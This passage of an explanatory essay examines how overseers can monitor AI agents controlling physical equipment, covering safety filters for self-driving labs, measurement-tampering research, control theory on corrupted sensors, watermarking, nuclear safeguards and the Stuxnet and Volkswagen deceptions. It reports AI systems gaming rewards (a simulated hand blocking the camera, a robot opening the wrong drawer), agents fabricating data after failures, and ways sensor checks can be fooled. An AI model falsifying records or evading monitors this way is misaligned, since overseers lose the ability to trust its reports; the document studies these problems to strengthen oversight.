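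A robot has to touch something to do its job, so on the real arm the system removes the target object from its map of obstacles. It identifies the target from the task description, so whoever writes that description also decides which object the filter stops protecting. This limit therefore depends more on someone's intentions than a weak heater's limit on heat does.

### Safe-SDL and the automated laboratory

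*Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework published in February by researchers at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and other Chinese institutions, applies these tools to self-driving laboratories. It addresses what it calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", where an AI writes a valid command that is physically dangerous. The safe set combines limits on temperature, pressure and robot arm positions with rules about which chemicals may be mixed and in what order steps may happen.

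A protocol called CRUTD checks each operation before it starts. The agent *creates* a request, and the system *reads* the sensors and reserves the equipment so no other agent can use it. The request then *undergoes* simulation in a digital twin, a computer model that the laboratory keeps matched to the real equipment. The system *tests* the whole simulated operation against the safe set, since a reaction can end at a safe temperature after passing through a dangerous one. It *does* the operation only after this test, then confirms the result. During the operation, a barrier-function filter on separate hardware adjusts commands as needed. The framework uses both methods because laboratory software sends commands one at a time, while the theorem assumes continuous control.

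In the framework's main example, an AI planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once to finish a reaction sooner. The digital twin predicts the temperature will spike to 300 °C, hotter than the reactor can handle, so the system rejects the plan. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes the test. A person could have caught the problem with the first plan only if they knew how much heat the reaction gives off.

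Safe-SDL takes its mathematical guarantee from Ames and colleagues and proves no new theorem about laboratories. The guarantee applies to a reactor only once someone has modeled it accurately enough and shown that its heating and cooling can keep it within the limits. That may be realistic for a well-studied reaction, but for a new one Safe-SDL recommends cautious assumptions about heat until experiments have measured it. Those assumptions restrict the work that self-driving laboratories are meant to speed up.

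The evidence from testing is thinner. Safe-SDL cites benchmarks in which language models often fail to recognise laboratory hazards. These show that laboratories need safeguards outside the model, but not that Safe-SDL's safeguards work. Its case studies describe systems built by others, such as the laboratory operating system UniLabOS, that share parts of its design. It presents the catalyst example as a documented intervention, but the 300 °C is a simulator's prediction. It does not compare accident rates with and without the framework. It proposes measures, including incidents per hour and the rate of false alarms, but leaves results from real deployments to later versions.

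The framework also claims that a single failure would have to get through several independent layers to cause physical harm. But the same mistake can affect several layers. If a bottle contains a different chemical from the one on its label, the simulation may predict a mild reaction, the test will approve it, and the filter will use the wrong figure for heat. A pressure-relief valve does not depend on the label. Safe-SDL includes such devices as a last line of protection because they work even if the entire control system fails. For processes that heat a material past 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, it also recommends limiting the total energy available, since no person could intervene in time.

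### Safe movements and right decisions

Even an accurate filter can prevent only harm that somebody has expressed in variables it can check. A household robot might hand someone a kitchen knife slowly, handle first, and within its limits on speed and force. This is helpful if the person is an adult who is cooking, but dangerous if the person is a toddler. A filter that checks positions, speeds and forces will allow both handovers, because the robot's movements can be almost identical and the injury comes afterwards, from what the child does with the knife.

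A force limit can also prevent the right action, as with the rib-breaking chest compressions mentioned earlier. Resuscitation guidelines call for pushing an adult's chest down by at least five centimetres, and a limit meant to prevent painful contact would stop a robot from doing this. Raising the limit would allow compressions, but it would also let the robot crush the chest of someone whose heart is beating. A pulse sensor could help distinguish these two cases, but it could not detect that a patient had signed an order refusing resuscitation.

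Some researchers are trying to build context into the filter. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mentions work that uses barrier functions to enforce "semantic safety constraints", which depend on what objects are as well as where they are. A rule such as "keep knives away from children" could become a region around each child that a knife may not enter. The filter can enforce this region reliably once it is defined, but another system must first recognise the child and the knife. If that system mistakes a toddler for a short adult, the filter can work as designed and still allow a knife near the toddler.

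An overseer can avoid some of these judgements by making the robot less useful. For example, if the knives are in a locked drawer, the robot can't reach them, whoever asks for one. ISO's standard also limits the problem by covering only workplaces that restrict public access and admit only working adults. Hartmann and colleagues list medical robots, household robots and service robots for the public among those the standard excludes, so it doesn't cover most of the places where a robot might meet a toddler or a patient.

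Digital systems can have fixed limits too. A £100 spending cap limits the loss to £100, whatever the agent intends. A limit of one email a day prevents little harm, because a single email can leak a password or a trade secret. Physical limits also vary in how much harm they prevent. Burns and broken bones depend closely on heat and force, so limiting heat and force can prevent them. The harm from a chemical product may depend little on either, since a laboratory can make a poison at the same temperature and pressure as a medicine. A heater limit would protect a technician beside the flask, but not someone who later swallowed its contents.

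## How sensors and telemetry can mislead an overseer

An overseer in a control room sees a thermometer reading rather than the flask itself, and a remote assistant for a driverless car sees only what its cameras send. The premise that physical actions are hard to hide therefore depends on the sensors, because a trace helps a remote overseer only if an instrument detects it and reports it accurately.

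### Why a reading may be false

Suppose the display shows 60 °C while the liquid is at 90 °C. The simplest explanation is a fault. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a jammed wind gauge that always shows "no wind". Nobody is controlling the error, so a second gauge would probably expose it, but until then an overseer may believe the day is calm. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) presents an algorithm that uses a map of causes and effects to tell a measurement error from a real change in the process. If the flask's temperature reading jumps while everything that depends on the temperature stays the same, a thermometer error is more likely than a real change.

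An outsider may also send false signals, which is called spoofing. Unlike a fault, spoofing lets someone choose a believable value and a convenient moment to send it. The people running the machine are then victims too, so they have good reason to help find the cause.

That changes when the operator misleads the overseer by withholding or falsifying data. The driverless-car company Cruise, for example, gave regulators an incomplete account of a crash in 2023. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) explains that arms inspectors must make sure nobody has altered their radiation detectors to hide a treaty violation. Comparing detectors of the same type can help, but ordinary wear and manufacturing differences also change the readings.

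Finally, the AI may have learned to produce good readings instead of good results, even without any wish to deceive. If developers reward an agent for a steady 60 °C in the record, training reinforces whatever behavior produces that record, and changing the record may be easier than controlling the flask's temperature. Training the agent to pass the overseer's checks can make this problem worse, because the agent may learn what the checks miss.

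### The camera-feed argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the last of these problems remains however carefully an overseer reads the sensors. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he writes that nobody knows a function of webcam input that guarantees that the world is "safe for us creatures outside the webcam".

Let s(w) be everything the sensors record in a world w, and let f be any test an overseer applies to that record. If a safe world w₁ and a harmful world w₂ produce the same record, then s(w₁) = s(w₂), so f(s(w₁)) = f(s(w₂)). The test passes both worlds or fails both. A more sophisticated test would not help, because the record does not contain the difference between the two worlds.

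Yudkowsky adds that the same problem affects training. An AI rewarded for human approval can get the same reward signal by doing what people want, by deceiving them, or by taking control of whatever issues the reward.

The argument shows that a harmful state of the world can produce good sensor readings, but not that a given AI could bring one about or how difficult that would be. A robot arm that can only lift boxes, for example, has few ways to falsify a dozen instruments that measure weight, heat and sound. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with AI far more capable than people, and he expects such obstacles to matter little for it. The argument also applies to digital actions, since a server log, like a sensor reading, is a record of what happened.

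### A diamond in a guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, turns the argument into a research problem. In its example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video people like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of those might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the predicted video still shows a diamond on its pedestal.

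More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors. But they do not want to rely on these sensors, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool all of them, and because they think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is guarding it.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the AI what happened instead of relying on the video. A model that correctly predicts a falsified video must in some sense represent the falsification. Developers could train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using simple cases in which people know the answer. But two different reporters would pass this training: one that puts the model's internal representation of what happened into words, and one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. They give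 the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, but differ when the video misleads people, which is when developers need the reporter.

Friedl and colleagues have since proved that a version of this worry is justified. They consider training that rewards answers an evaluator judges correct and does not favor some high-performing agents over others. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent ends up imitating the evaluator instead of reporting its own beliefs. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, the result may be an imitator if the evaluator would make mistakes in other situations.

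The second result shows that training may go wrong, but not how often. It also does not rule out methods that examine the inside of a model instead of only its answers. Even if an AI has answered honestly about every flask that people could check, an overseer of machines cannot be sure that it answered honestly about the flasks they could not.

### From a simulated hand to tampered measurements

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents trained on people's comparisons of pairs of short video clips. In one task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it. The camera worked properly, but the evaluators were misled because they saw the scene from only one angle. The researchers fixed that particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help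 people judge depth.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tested whether information a model had learned could be used to detect false measurements. They built four text datasets in which each example came with several measurements. In some examples, called "fake positives", every measurement indicated a good outcome although the actual outcome was bad.

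| Collection | What the detector must find out | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond remains after a short program has run | Shine, hardness and a printed description of the contents | Four techniques beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story will reach its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank, a list of transactions | Three techniques beat the baselines but stayed well short of the ceiling |
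| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three features that a rewritten text should then have | Two techniques beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is right | Its results on test cases | No new technique beat the baselines |

Roger and colleagues trained the detectors on a trusted set, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and an untrusted set, in which some measurements were false but not labeled as false. They then gave each detector pairs of one real success and one fake, and counted how often it scored the real one higher. Random guessing would score 50%. The ceiling was the score of a model trained on the correct answers.

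One of the better techniques looked for signs of failed tampering. If an AI falsifies the video from only one of two cameras, the two videos will disagree, whereas if the task fails without tampering, both will usually show the failure. This supports the premise that hiding is difficult, because a successful fake has to keep every measurement consistent with the others. Roger and colleagues caution that some kinds of tampering might leave no evidence even when they fail.

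The researchers expect detection to be most useful where the outcome is concrete and soon visible, such as at a power plant. An AI told to generate electricity might instead buy and resell it, or interfere with the meters. People could check whether the plant was generating, as long as the measurements were sound. But nothing in the experiments resembled a plant. The researchers wrote the tampering into the examples themselves, and no AI was trying to evade the detectors.

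### What has changed since 2023

Detectors have improved on a related problem, spotting unusual processing inside a model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reported that methods for doing this sometimes worked very well, but inconsistently, with large differences between models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reported better results. Its method makes many slightly altered copies of a model and checks whether their error on a new input rises and falls with their error on trusted examples. If it does not, the model probably handled the input in an unusual way. On the kind of pairwise test that Roger and colleagues used, the method scored at least 98% at finding backdoors (planted behaviours that a trigger sets off) in language models.

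Nobody has shown that this carries over to falsified measurements. Even a detector that scored 98% would leave an overseer with a lot of work. It might catch 90% of tampered records while wrongly flagging 5% of genuine ones. If one record in a thousand were tampered with, fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct.

Researchers also have better evidence of how misleading behaviour arises in training. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the story of the simulated hand, notes that the problem becomes more complex when the judge is another machine. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied such a judge, a model called Robometer that estimates from eight images whether an attempt succeeded. They used it to train a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer. The arm's success rate rose from 17.2% to about 27%, but the rate at which it failed by opening the wrong drawer also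 rose, from 14.1% to 25%. When they instead trained the arm using the simulator's own record of whether the right drawer had opened, success rose and wrong-drawer failures stayed about the same.

The cause was how Robometer scored failures. Most failed attempts achieved little and scored low, but opening the wrong drawer looked like progress. Robometer ranked successes above failures 85% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong drawer, which is barely better than guessing. A developer who checked only the judge's overall accuracy and the arm's success rate would have been satisfied with both.

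The effect also appeared on a real arm. In 120 trials per version, the original version opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the version trained with Robometer 24.2%, and the version trained on the simulator's record 10%. The drawers were in plain view and nobody had tampered with the camera. Luo and colleagues could predict the problem from the robot's untrained attempts, and correcting the score removed it, but someone first had to think of checking for wrong drawers.

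Agents that do research on computers already falsify results without being told to. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on AI in the earth sciences, describes agents that, when a download failed, filled in random numbers under names that suggested climate or weather model output. *PRBench* (2026), which tests agents on reproducing physics papers, found that some invented data in the required format after running into errors. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected, but warns that such figures come almost entirely from expert reviewers or a single AI judge.

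These agents were handling files rather than instruments, but a laboratory agent that writes up its own measurements could fill a gap in the same way. Someone reading the record would then see a plausible temperature that was never measured.

### Stuxnet

People carried out the longest deceptions on record. Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged the fast-spinning centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Natanz in Iran. Schneier's *More Stuxnet News* quotes a New York Times report that called it a joint Israeli and American project and said the plant's operators saw recordings of normal readings while the software was operating.

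The security company Symantec found that an early version of Stuxnet was in operation between 2007 and 2009, and perhaps from 2005. Researchers discovered Stuxnet only in the summer of 2010, so it went unrecognised for about three years or more.

*Countdown to Zero Day*, a book by the journalist Kim Zetter, reports that international inspectors visiting Natanz in January 2010 noticed centrifuges failing at an unprecedented rate. Neither they nor, apparently, the Iranian technicians knew why. The clue to the cause came from ordinary computers five months later, when a computer-security firm in Belarus examined some Iranian computers that kept crashing and found the malicious files.

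Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, show why the damage was hard to interpret. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, but up to 10% normally broke each year. At that rate, about 217 of the 8,692 centrifuges installed as of November 2009 would have broken in three months. The excess was large, but poor manufacturing could also have explained it. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during those months, so an overseer who ignored the falsified displays and measured only output would have seen an improvement.

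Five months after Stuxnet was discovered, Albright and colleagues called it a reasonable explanation but said questions remained. The code was available to study by then, but the evidence was still incomplete.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen deceived emissions regulators even though the test measurements were accurate. From 2008, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that made them run cleaner during official tests than on the road, so the low readings did not reflect their emissions in normal driving. Around 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

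Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by measuring exhaust while driving. In May 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and another 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed laboratory tests. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but regulators kept testing and found that the update had not solved the problem. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next models without an explanation.

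The deception had lasted about seven years. It continued for 16 months after the road tests because the anomaly they revealed did not yet prove intent. Emissions testing is also subject to simpler fraud, such as falsified inspection reports. *Recursive Binary Identification under Data Tampering and Non-Persistent Excitation* (2025) treats these reports as wrong labels in a dataset, and found in simulations that methods that allow for tampering judge cars more accurately than methods that trust every report.

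### What concealment costs

In both cases, physical evidence existed all along. Centrifuges broke, and the cars emitted exhaust on every journey. Volkswagen could not have hidden that exhaust from anyone who measured it on the road, but it did not need to, because for years the official results came from a laboratory. The pollution was physical, but software concealed it, and once that software existed, installing it in another car cost almost nothing.

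This also qualifies the claim, cited earlier from the RAND study of extinction scenarios, that concealment gets harder as the tonnage grows. Millions of cars produced a large amount of pollution in total, but it came from separate exhaust pipes and mixed with pollution from other sources. Ordinary breakage similarly helped hide the sabotage at Natanz. A large effect is much easier to hide when it is spread thinly or resembles a familiar problem than when it stands out from its surroundings.

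The two deceptions lasted three years and seven years, far longer than the PocketOS deletion went unnoticed. Those durations are not typical, since crude deceptions caught on the first day seldom become famous, and nobody can count those still hidden. Both cases also involved skilled people with ample resources, so they don't show how well an AI would do.

The premise that physical actions are hard to hide is therefore strongest where people outside the operator's control can take their own measurements, as they can on a public road. It is much weaker in a closed laboratory where the agent can write to every record and nobody else weighs the chemicals or examines the waste. To hide an overheated flask from that laboratory's remote overseer, the agent may only need to change the recorded temperature, which is a digital action.

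## What independent measurements can and cannot reveal

Falsifying a flask's recorded temperature hides overheating only if nobody measures anything else that depends on the temperature. A hot liquid also warms its surroundings and evaporates faster. A robot arm that moves a box uses electricity, makes noise and shifts weight from one shelf to another. True readings agree because they come from the same event, so someone who falsifies one has to work out what all the others should show.

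### A heat balance on a small reactor

Take a small reactor with a jacket through which cooling water flows. The record shows the liquid at a steady 60 °C, but it is really at 90 °C. Two other readings, the water's flow and how much it warms on the way through, are enough to expose the error. When temperatures are steady, the heat that leaves the liquid must equal the heat that the water carries away:

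k(T − W) = fcd

T is the temperature of the liquid and W is the average temperature of the water in the jacket. For each degree of difference between them, k watts pass through the wall. On the right, f is the flow in kilograms per second, c is the heat capacity of water (4,180 joules per kilogram per degree) and d is how many degrees the water warms.

Say k is 10 watts per degree, and one litre of water a minute enters at 15 °C and leaves at 25 °C. The water carries away about 700 watts, so the liquid must be at about 90 °C, 70 degrees hotter than the water's average of 20 °C. If the liquid were at 60 °C, it would warm the water to only about 21 °C.

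Someone could make the record consistent again by lowering the recorded flow to 0.57 litres a minute. The record would then account for only 34 litres an hour, but 60 would still run into the drain, and anyone with a bucket and a watch could measure the difference.

The balance shows that the readings are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. A faulty flow meter would cause the same discrepancy even if the reactor really were at 60 °C. The check is also too coarse to catch small errors. If the liquid were at 62 °C instead of 60 °C, the outgoing water would be only about 0.3 °C warmer, a difference an ordinary thermometer might not detect.

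### How many false readings an overseer can correct

Control engineers have worked out when an overseer can recover a system's true state despite false readings. They call a system observable if its sensor readings over time, together with a model of its behavior, determine its state. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) found how many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate. In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) expressed this limit in terms of observability. An overseer can recover the state despite any s corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

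To see why the number doubles, suppose that after some set of 2s sensors is removed, the remaining sensors give the same readings in two different states, A and B. Split the removed sensors into two groups of s. If the true state is A, an attacker who controls the first group can make it show what it would show in B. If the true state is B, an attacker who controls the second group can make it show what it would show in A. As in the previous section's camera-feed argument, the full set of readings is then identical in both cases, so no calculation can determine which state is the true one.

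The simplest case is several thermometers measuring the same temperature. One accurate thermometer is enough to determine the temperature, so the system stays observable until the last one is removed. Tolerating s false readings takes 2s + 1 thermometers, so three tolerate one false reading and five tolerate two. If three thermometers show 60, 60 and 90 °C and at most one is false, the liquid is at 60 °C. If two might be false, it could be at 90 °C. Four thermometers still tolerate only one false reading, because two false readings could tie with two true ones. Shoukry and Tabuada show that no system's state can be recovered once half its sensors are corrupted.

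An overseer needs fewer thermometers to detect that something is wrong than to work out the true temperature. If two of three readings are false, the overseer can still see that the three don't all match, and can stop the heater without knowing which reading is correct.

The sensors don't have to measure the same thing. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems (in the mathematical sense of "almost all") can tolerate the corruption of fewer than half their sensors. But a real plant can be an exception. If only one sensor responds to a particular valve, nothing else can correct that sensor.

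The theorem makes no assumption about the false values, which can be as large or as cleverly chosen as an attacker likes. Its other assumptions are demanding:

- The overseer has an accurate linear model of the system and knows what inputs it receives.
- The number of corrupted sensors stays within a known limit, and they are the same ones throughout.
- Sound sensors are exact. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes that the guarantee of exact recovery applies only without noise in the sensors or the process.

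The limit on corrupted sensors is the hardest of these to justify, because the overseer has to assume it before looking at the data. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, explains that without such a limit, neither adding sensors nor measuring for longer helps, since every new reading may contain a new unknown error. Even with a limit, working out how many false readings a system can tolerate may mean checking every subset of its sensors, or about a trillion subsets for a system with 40 sensors.

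### Ten thermometers on one network

Fawzi and colleagues point out that what appears to be an attack on a sensor may be an attack on the link that carries its readings. If ten thermometers send their readings over one network, someone who takes control of that network can corrupt all ten readings at once.

Suppose each thermometer has a 1% chance of being corrupted. If the chances are independent, the risk that five or more of the ten are corrupted is about one in 40 million. If the 1% is instead the chance that someone controls the network they share, the risk is one in a hundred. Adding ten more thermometers to that network would not reduce this risk. A glass thermometer that a technician reads by eye would give the overseer a reading that does not depend on the network. An agent with permission to change the laboratory's database can alter the readings just as an attacker who controls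 the network can.

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calculated how much independent measurements help in a model of a mobile phone network. A monitor watches a learned controller and switches to a verified fallback when the network nears an unsafe state. Some of the monitor's measurements come from phones, which an attacker might influence, and others come from counters inside the base station. Adding three counters that the attacker could not corrupt raised the number of corrupted measurements the monitor could tolerate from two to six. Those three alone were enough to determine the network's state, so the monitor could tolerate any number of false measurements among the others.

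The figures apply to one network layout, but the reasoning carries over to a laboratory. An overseer may gain more by fully protecting a few well-chosen instruments than by partly protecting all of them. Al-Eryani also found that a monitor can tolerate more corruption if it only has to determine whether the system is safe, rather than its whole state. But a monitor that reads only the agents' own messages cannot tolerate any corruption, however well it detects honest mistakes.

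### Tamper-evident logs

Software engineers can protect a record with a tamper-evident log, which has no equivalent in a thermometer. Each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An attacker could recalculate every later fingerprint, but the latest one would then differ from any copy held by someone else. Unlike the heat balance, this check has practically no margin of error and will reveal a single altered digit.

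But the log protects an entry only after it has been written. A thermometer that has slipped out of the liquid can send correctly signed readings of the air above it, and the log will preserve them unchanged. As Al-Eryani puts it, authenticating a channel doesn't make its content true. A laboratory therefore needs to check both whether the readings are plausible and whether anybody has changed them since they were logged.

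For many digital actions, the log alone is more informative than it would be for a physical action, because the system records the event directly rather than through a sensor. Digital actions can also leave several traces. An email may appear in the logs of the sender's and the recipient's providers, and a payment in the books of two banks. Accountants also enforce a rule similar to a conservation law in physics, that money leaving one account has to arrive in another.

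If somebody takes ten grams of a chemical from a bottle, the bottle weighs ten grams less, and an overseer with a scale can detect the loss days later. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so an overseer can detect it only from a record of the copying or by finding the copy elsewhere. Physical actions are therefore easier to oversee when the danger is that something goes missing.

### Secret signals that a true reading must contain

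All the checks described so far depend on readings disagreeing. An overseer can also test the sensors actively by making a small, secret change to the process and seeing whether the readings respond. Engineers call this physical watermarking, and some developed it in response to replayed readings like those at Natanz.

A trusted device could sit between the agent and a heater that warms half a litre of water. Every two minutes, the device would toss a virtual coin and add or subtract 30 watts without telling the agent. Each change should make the water about 1.7 °C warmer or cooler than it would otherwise have been. The overseer would then compare the tosses with the recorded temperatures. Someone who prepared a record without knowing the tosses would match 20 tosses in a row by luck about once in a million attempts.

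*DynaMark* (2025), a scheme for industrial machine tools, adds a random number to each command and adjusts the typical size of these numbers to the state of the machine. The overseer then tests statistically whether the readings respond as the machine's known behaviour predicts.

*Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) proves that, under this method, even if every sensor is corrupted and the sensors work together, they can escape detection only if the distortion they add has an average power of zero, meaning that its squared size averages zero over time. This doesn't contradict the rule about half the sensors, because the method detects false readings without recovering the true ones. The result requires a secure communication network, sound actuators and a known linear model of the process. The guarantee also applies only to long-run averages. A minute of false readings barely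 changes an average taken over days but may be long enough for a runaway reaction.

The secret signal also disturbs the work. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) treats the design as a trade-off between controlling the process well and detecting replayed data. A culture that has to stay within half a degree could not tolerate the temperature swings in the heater example, and a signal small enough for it would take longer to distinguish from ordinary noise.

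Watermarks can also help with attribution. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) describes a way to hide a pattern in a robot's movements that an auditor can detect with outside cameras. The auditor can then check whether a particular control program is moving the robot, without access to its hardware. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) uses a related test to help a car identify which of the vehicles it can see is sending it messages.

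### How nuclear inspectors combine their checks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most developed system for checking physical activity that people might want to hide. Its inspectors verify that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They assume that any single source of evidence may fail or mislead, so they combine several.

Nuclear inspectors first compare a facility with the design that the country has declared, according to a tutorial from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. They then fit seals and cameras so they can later tell whether anyone has opened a container or moved its contents. The cameras authenticate their images, which lets headquarters detect alterations. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes newer equipment, including a laser curtain that detects intrusions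 into a whole storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask separately.

Nuclear material accounting works like the reactor's heat balance. The material present at the start of a period, plus what arrived, minus what left, should equal the material present at the end. Inspectors check the operator's figures against their own measurements and against samples analyzed by a network of laboratories in more than a dozen countries. They also take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared material.

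The accounts' margin of error grows with the size of the plant. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. A plant that handled 800 kilograms a year and measured it to within 1% could lose that much without the accounts clearly showing it. The seals, cameras and visits matter most at such plants because they don't depend on weighing plutonium accurately.

Nuclear inspections take a lot of equipment and labour. In June 2025 the IAEA's safeguards department was using about 55,600 pieces of equipment, bought for more than €259 million, and it expected replacements to cost more than countries had usually contributed. Inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at more than 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That is an average of about ten days per facility. The agency does more checks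 where a country could produce weapons material quickly.

Few laboratories could afford the whole system, but many could copy parts of it. A laboratory that lets an agent run experiments overnight could seal the cabinet of hazardous reagents, weigh the bottles each week and have someone from outside the team visit unannounced. These checks would work less well than they do for uranium, which is scarce, radioactive and subject to treaties. Common solvents evaporate, spill and get poured down the drain, so a missing half-litre may not be a sign of misuse.

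### When the inspectors cannot get in

The system also depends on access. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June 2025, after Israel and then the United States attacked nuclear sites there. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade. In June 2026, the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the attacked sites, meaning an unbroken record of where the material is and whether anyone has moved it. Cameras and seals can preserve that record, but once it is broken, inspectors have to find the material and measure it again.

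By November 2026, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, and the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Diplomats suspect that there is an enrichment plant inside a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Satellite images show vehicles near the complex but do not reveal whether the plant contains nuclear material, Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*. As solid metal, 440 kilograms of uranium would fill only about 23 litres.

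The inspectors at least know they are missing something, because they measured the stockpile before. An overseer may have no such warning about a place that was never on the list of sites to monitor, such as a second laboratory where an agent has rented time. Even if every instrument in the first laboratory were accurate and independent, none would register what happened in the second.

### What accurate readings leave open

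A balance also cannot reveal a quantity that nobody measures. Volkswagen's cars passed official emissions tests for years because the tests did not measure their exhaust on the road. An overseer could not use the reactor's heat balance to tell a poison from a medicine if making them gave off the same heat. The overseer would need to analyze the product chemically, and would first have to suspect that it might be the wrong one.

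Correct readings can also support a false conclusion. Over several months, minerals from the water may coat the reactor's jacket and reduce k from 10 to 6 watts per degree. Liquid at 90 °C then warms the water by 6.2 °C, almost exactly as much as liquid at 60 °C did when the jacket was clean. If the recorded temperature is a false 60 °C, the balance will appear correct to an overseer who still uses the old value of k. The flow meter and water thermometers are working, and nobody has tampered with them. Finding the mistake requires a separate thermometer in the liquid, or someone who knows enough about old cooling jackets to doubt the calculation.

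## Whether an overseer can recognise a dangerous experiment in chemistry or biology

An overseer can have accurate readings from every instrument in a laboratory and still not know whether an experiment is dangerous. Laboratory robots mostly perform a few operations, such as measuring liquids, mixing, heating and filtering, which can look the same whether the product is a medicine or a poison. Operations like these are called dual-use steps because they serve both harmless and harmful ends.

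To recognise a dangerous experiment, the overseer has to find out what the product is, what it would do to a living body, and what somebody wants it for. Chemical analysis can usually identify the product. Its effects have to be tested or predicted, and no instrument can measure its intended use.

### Eight million products from three choices

A laboratory that builds molecules with three positions, each filled by any of 200 building blocks, can make 200 × 200 × 200 = 8 million different products. A machine testing one a minute, nonstop, would need about 15 years to test them all. A fourth position would raise the number of products to 1.6 billion and the testing time to about 3,000 years. Biology has the same problem. DNA has four letters, so a stretch only 12 letters long has almost 17 million possible sequences.

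If the robot makes all 8 million products by adding three building blocks in turn, a log of volumes and temperatures could look the same for each one. A log that also names the bottles would identify the product if the labels were right. But perhaps nobody has made that product before, so the overseer could identify it and still have no record of its effects.

A list therefore cannot include every dangerous case, but it can cover more of them by naming families instead of single products. For example, a rule against one building block in the first position covers 40,000 products. If only 40 of those are dangerous, the rule blocks 999 harmless products for each dangerous one. A rule that also specifies the second building block covers 200 products and blocks far less legitimate work, but it may miss closely related products that are dangerous for the same reason.

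Software can help by predicting what a molecule will do. At a thousand predictions a second, it could check all 8 million products in a little over two hours, before anyone made one. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), recommends using AI this way to identify chemicals of concern early. In 2022, researchers reported that a commercial drug-discovery model could also generate tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic.

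A prediction is still weaker evidence than a test. Models tend to be least reliable for molecules unlike the ones they learned from, which are the ones an overseer most needs help with. A model that wrongly labelled 1% of the harmless products as toxic would produce about 80,000 false warnings.

### Distinguishability and integration

Arms-control negotiators have faced a similar problem for a century, because weapons factories can look like factories that make ordinary goods. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies to explain why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. They attribute much of the difference to how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology (integration).

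A rival can count battleships from a distance because they have heavy guns and armour that cargo ships lack, but inspectors need a closer look when distinguishability is low. High integration makes states reluctant to allow one, because inspectors who come to check for weapons will also see unrelated military or commercial secrets. When a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, states need intrusive inspections but are unwilling to accept them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for agreements.

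They rate chemistry low on distinguishability. A lethal liquid and a common industrial one can both be clear and colourless, so somebody has to take a sample to tell them apart. Much of the equipment in a chemical plant can make many different products, and the industry produces well over 70,000 substances. Biology is no easier. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, according to the national-security publication War on the Rocks.

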